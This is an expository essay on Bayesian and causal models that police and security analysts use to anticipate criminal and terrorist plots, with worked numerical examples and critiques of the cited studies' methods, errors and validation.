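A police force that suspects a gang of planning a specific landing can't run a field trial. It has a few past cases and some experienced officers to draw on, and it must decide soon. Drury and Smith, statisticians at the University of Warwick, describe how their group and several policing organisations build models under these conditions.

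The officers first describe how a certain type of crime unfolds, and the analysts turn this account into a list of variables and then a graph. Drury and Smith settle the graph before the probabilities because the reasons behind the graph usually change more slowly. The analysts then fill in the factors, borrowing some from models of similar crimes, estimating others from past records and asking experts for the rest. In the port example, the detection rates might come from an existing model of another crime at the same ports, while officers would have to judge how likely an agent is to hear about new checks. After running the model, the two groups revise it until the officers find no shortcoming that matters for the decision. Drury and Smith call such a model "requisite".

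The statisticians usually can't see secret police records, so they build one version of the model from public sources while the police keep a parallel version behind a firewall. Where only the police have good information, the statisticians put in plausible dummy numbers for the police to overwrite. The police then report problems in general terms, such as that the model learns too slowly to be useful. Secrecy also protects the model, because a suspect who knew which signs the police were watching could hide or fake them.

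### Libraries of plot models

The Warwick group concentrates on crimes that need preparation, which it calls plots. Bunnin and Smith developed the three-level model in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Criminal Investigations* (2019) after several years of discussions with policing agencies. The deepest level is the phase the plot has reached, including an inactive phase for someone who has given up. The middle level contains the tasks a person in each phase tends to carry out, and the top level contains the signs the police can observe. The police rarely see the phases or tasks directly. *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups* (2020) extends the approach from individuals to groups.

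Signs affect the estimate of the phase only through the tasks. Suppose officers give a 10% chance that a person is preparing a smuggling run. People preparing one carry out a certain task 60% of the time, and others do so 10% of the time. A sign appears 70% of the time when the task is under way and 20% of the time otherwise. The sign therefore appears for 50% of those preparing a run and 25% of the others, so seeing it raises the estimate from 10% to only 18%.

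If the sign doesn't appear, the estimate falls to 7%. But if the person has learned to hide it, so that it appears no more often during the task than at other times, its absence is uninformative and the estimate should stay at 10%. A model built on old habits would still lower the estimate to 7% and falsely reassure the police.

A library stores one such model for each type of crime. Similar crimes often share their phases, and sometimes a few tasks, so each new model can reuse factors from earlier ones. Assumptions can also reduce the number of probabilities a factor needs. For example, a table of moves among six phases has 30 free probabilities, but assuming that nobody returns from the inactive phase removes five. Drury and Smith expect phases to change slowly and signs to change quickly as technology and criminal methods develop, so the police have to update the factors for signs most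 often.

Ramiah, Hastie and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries*, define a general class of models for plots in which the adversary must complete preparatory phases to succeed. They show that these models remain causal when the adversary is intelligent, and use one in a decision analysis of how to frustrate a planned terrorist attack. These phases matter because an adversary can avoid a particular port but can't skip a phase that every version of the plot requires. The adversary can still change how it completes that phase, and the defender may be wrong that the phase is necessary.

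### Why past cases mislead

Adding past cases doesn't always improve a model, because records on adversaries are missing in systematic ways. The police often learn what happened from court hearings and incident reports only after a plot has succeeded or failed, and they learn most about the people they catch.

Suppose the police want to estimate what share of agents hear about new checks, and they interview everyone they arrested in a similar campaign elsewhere. That campaign faced 60 careful agents, 95% of whom heard about the checks, and 40 careless ones, 60% of whom did. Overall, 81% heard. But the police caught only 10% of the careful agents and half of the careless ones, so about 68% of those they interviewed had heard. In the port example, perfect checks at port 1 stopped being worthwhile once the chance of hearing passed about 77%. Police who relied on the interviews would therefore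 favor checks that reduce detection, even if they interviewed ten times as many prisoners.

Records on innocent people are also missing, because the police may not keep them. If innocent people in the smuggling example carried out the task 30% of the time instead of 10%, the sign would raise the estimate to only 14%. Drury and Smith suggest that the police update the relevant factors before deleting such records, and use ordinary surveys to learn how often the public carries out such tasks.

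When a past case has no missing data, the police can update each factor separately. But if a variable in the middle of the graph is always missing, several explanations may fit equally well however many cases there are, as with the adversary's values in the two-route example. Drury and Smith conclude that strong prior judgement is then needed to choose between them. This makes the model usable, but the quality of the choice depends on the quality of that judgement.

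### What discovery algorithms can't see

Many causal discovery algorithms, which try to learn the graph from data, assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Vonk and colleagues tell analysts to check this assumption before choosing an algorithm. Unrecorded intent violates it. Suppose half the people on a watch list intend to smuggle. Among those who do, 80% hire a boat and 80% visit a certain beach, independently of each other. Among the rest, 20% do each, also independently. Without a record of intent, the data show that 68% of people who hire a boat visit the beach, against 32% of those who don't.

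An algorithm that assumes no hidden common cause has to connect the two variables with an arrow. If it draws the arrow from boats to visits, it predicts that a ban on boat hire will reduce visits from 50% to 32%. In fact the ban would leave visits at 50%, unless people reacted to it. An algorithm that allowed for hidden causes could avoid this mistake, but it couldn't determine from these two variables alone whether a hidden cause or a direct effect linked them. Old records also don't show who would hear of new checks, as in the port example.

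Discovery is more practical when the important variables are measurable. *From inference to influence* (Vonk, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, applies it to armed conflict in 294 Iraqi subdistricts, using data on weather, wheat production, population density and violent events. The algorithm found a graph broadly similar to the one expected from earlier research, but several specific predictions failed. For example, the graph showed no direct effect of soil moisture on conflict, and more wheat production went with more conflict instead of less.

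Vonk and colleagues used the same 294 observations to find the graph and to estimate its effects. They call this "double dipping" and warn that it can make confidence intervals unreliable. The model's fit was mostly acceptable, but it was checked against the data used to build the model. The graph has no variable for what armed groups know or plan, so it can't show how they would react to a new policy.

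### Breaking up an expert's forecast

When no record can supply a factor, analysts use elicitation, a structured way of questioning experts to obtain probabilities. Some methods combine the experts' separate answers mathematically. Drury and Smith think police teams may do better with the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator leads a discussion towards a consensus, because officers who work together are more likely to reach one. Officers who work together may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

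Forecasting an adversary's choice is especially difficult. Insua and colleagues note that nearly 30% of the questions put to experts in a 2016 study involved adversaries. They derive the probability of an attack through adversarial risk analysis (ARA) instead of asking for it directly.

In one example, the defender thinks that an attacker expects to succeed 50% to 100% of the time against an undefended target and 10% to 40% of the time against a defended one. A failed attack is worth 0 to the attacker and a successful one is worth 1. On this scale, staying away has an uncertain value that averages one third. The attacker attacks if its expected chance of success is higher than that value. This gives a 92% probability of attack without the defence and 43% with it.

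Insua and colleagues report that ARA gives more precise forecasts than direct questioning, but their evidence doesn't support this. They assumed that a direct forecast could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, provided attacks were more likely without a defence, which gives a variance of about 0.056. For ARA, they fixed the defender's judgements, repeated the calculation 10,000 times with 10,000 random draws each, and found a variance of about 0.000022. But every repetition estimated the same number, 2/3 for the undefended target, and sampling error alone would produce that variance (2/3 × 1/3 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.000022). More draws would reduce it further without adding any information about the attacker.

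Earlier empirical studies have tested breaking judgements into parts. To test adversarial risk analysis (ARA) itself, researchers could randomly assign experts to answer either direct questions or questions broken into parts about adversaries whose choices will soon become known, then compare the accuracy of the two groups' forecasts.

### Choosing a graph and checking its payoffs

Vonk and colleagues' guide from 2025 explains what an analyst has to supply for each kind of model:

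| Model | Suitable when | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | Nobody's strategic choice needs modelling | The graph and all its factors |
| Influence diagram | One party is deciding | The same, except for that party's decisions, plus its payoffs |
| Causal game | Several parties respond to one another | The graph, the factors for chance events and every party's payoffs |
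| Causal Bayesian game | The parties may disagree about the graph | Several graphs, the payoffs, and each party's beliefs about the graphs and the others' beliefs |

The guide computes equilibria for invented examples, without eliciting anything from experts or checking the results against real events. That is reasonable for a guide, but one example shows how easily a model can go wrong. A state threatens to retaliate against a rival that has a 75% chance of being protected from retaliation. In the guide's equilibrium, the rival never attacks. Vonk's version in the thesis has two equilibria, and a protected rival attacks in both.

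The two versions differ because the guide's table swaps the payoffs for two outcomes. In the guide, a rival that attacks a bluffing state loses 1, whereas in the thesis it gains 1. The example has no data to check the table against, but putting each payoff into words and asking whether it makes sense would have exposed the mistake.

### A model of hybrid threats

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, published in March 2026 by Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, uses numbers elicited from analysts to compare five responses to the threat of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, along with doing nothing. The researchers drew initial probability distributions from the literature. Seven analysts, most of them junior, then looked at charts of these distributions and adjusted them once. The researchers used the adjusted distributions to generate 1,000 scenarios with different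 costs, damages and chances of deterring the attacker.

The first version of the model treats the attacker's response as a probability. It most often selected restricting a hostile state's access to the market as the best measure, which is hard to reconcile with the inputs. The restrictions cost $400 million on average, while sharing intelligence with allies costs $150 million and leaves expected damage of about $100 million. Intelligence sharing should therefore be the best measure in most scenarios. The paper's optimisation formula adds the cost of a measure instead of subtracting it, which may explain the result. The paper also defines one set of inputs in two ways, as the chance that the attacker goes ahead and as the chance that a measure dissuades it. The average for market restrictions is 20%, so they deter well under the first definition but poorly under the second.

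In the second version, the attacker chooses its best response, and the researchers solve for the equilibrium. The defender now chooses intelligence sharing in 712 of the 1,000 scenarios and market restrictions in 110, and the attacker attacks in only 19. Much of the apparent deterrence comes from making a hidden intervention visible. The first version assumes that the attacker doesn't learn about intelligence sharing, so sharing can't deter it, but the second solves the game as if the attacker sees which measure the defender has chosen.

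The researchers then measured how much each input affected the result. The attacker's response had the most influence for five of the six options. This helps in deciding what to study next, but an input can strongly affect the predicted losses without changing which option is best.

### Which belief would reverse the decision?

A defender can instead look for the smallest change in a belief about the adversary that would reverse the decision. In Insua and colleagues' example, the probability of an attack is 92% without the defence and 43% with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack costs the defender 100, the defence costs 50, and attacks succeed 75% of the time without the defence and 25% with it. The expected loss is then about 69 without the defence and 61 with it, including the cost of the defence, so the defender should buy it.

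Changing one belief at a time gives these turning points:

| Belief about the attacker | Original assumption | The defence stops being worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it knows about the defence | 100% | The chance is below about 34% |
| Its expected chance of success against the defence | 10% to 40% | It expects to succeed at least half the time |
| Value it places on staying away | One third on average | The value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or tends to be higher |
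| Chance that, if deterred, it attacks another equally valuable, undefended target | 0% | The chance is above about 22% |

The second belief would have to move well outside the range that the defender thought possible, so it needs little more attention. The fourth is more worrying, because a displacement of 22% would not be surprising. The analyst should ask the experts about that figure directly, preferably ones who don't know which answer would favour the defence.

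Changing beliefs one at a time can also make a decision look safer than it is. The defence still lowers the expected loss if the attacker has only a 60% chance of knowing about it, and it still does if 15% of deterred attackers move to the other target. If both are true, the expected loss with the defence rises to 68.9, slightly more than the 68.75 without it.

### Checking a defence when nothing happens

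Sensitivity analysis shows which beliefs matter but not whether they are true. Testing them is hard when a defence succeeds, because a year without attacks may mean that the defence deterred an attack or that nobody was planning one. Suppose a target would be attacked in 5% of years if the defence deterred nobody, and in 1% if it worked. The probability of ten years without an attack would be about 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. A defender who began with even odds would then be only 60% confident that the defence works. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 73 years without an attack.

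Acting on a forecast can also destroy the evidence for it. If the police estimate that ten people each have an 80% chance of committing a crime and arrest them all beforehand, none of them commits one. Scoring the forecasts against crimes committed would make them look badly wrong, even if every one was sound.

Developers therefore rely on other checks. Drury and Smith run their programs on cases simulated from the model, which can reveal errors in the code but not wrong assumptions about criminals. They also use artificial data that the police have adjusted to resemble secret records, but acknowledge that this test is only as good as the data. Past cases are more informative, though they over-represent people the police caught. Drury and Smith say that one early model predicted phases very well despite an "extremely dubious" assumption that tasks evolve independently, but they give no figures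 for its accuracy.

The hybrid-threat researchers compare their conclusions with earlier studies, but agreement is weak support because some of the model's inputs came from the same literature. Vonk acknowledges in the thesis that the field lacks rigorous empirical validation, and that secrecy and deliberate concealment limit both the available data and how well models can be checked.

Plot models can be checked even when an arrest prevents the crime, because they also predict the tasks that lead up to it. Before an arrest, the police could record the probability that a suspect has completed each task, and later compare these forecasts with what searches and court evidence reveal. A few dozen cases with several tasks each could be enough to reveal serious overconfidence. To test forecasts of how suspects react to an intervention, the police would also need to record in advance what they expect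 suspects to do if they learn of it, and then find out which suspects did.
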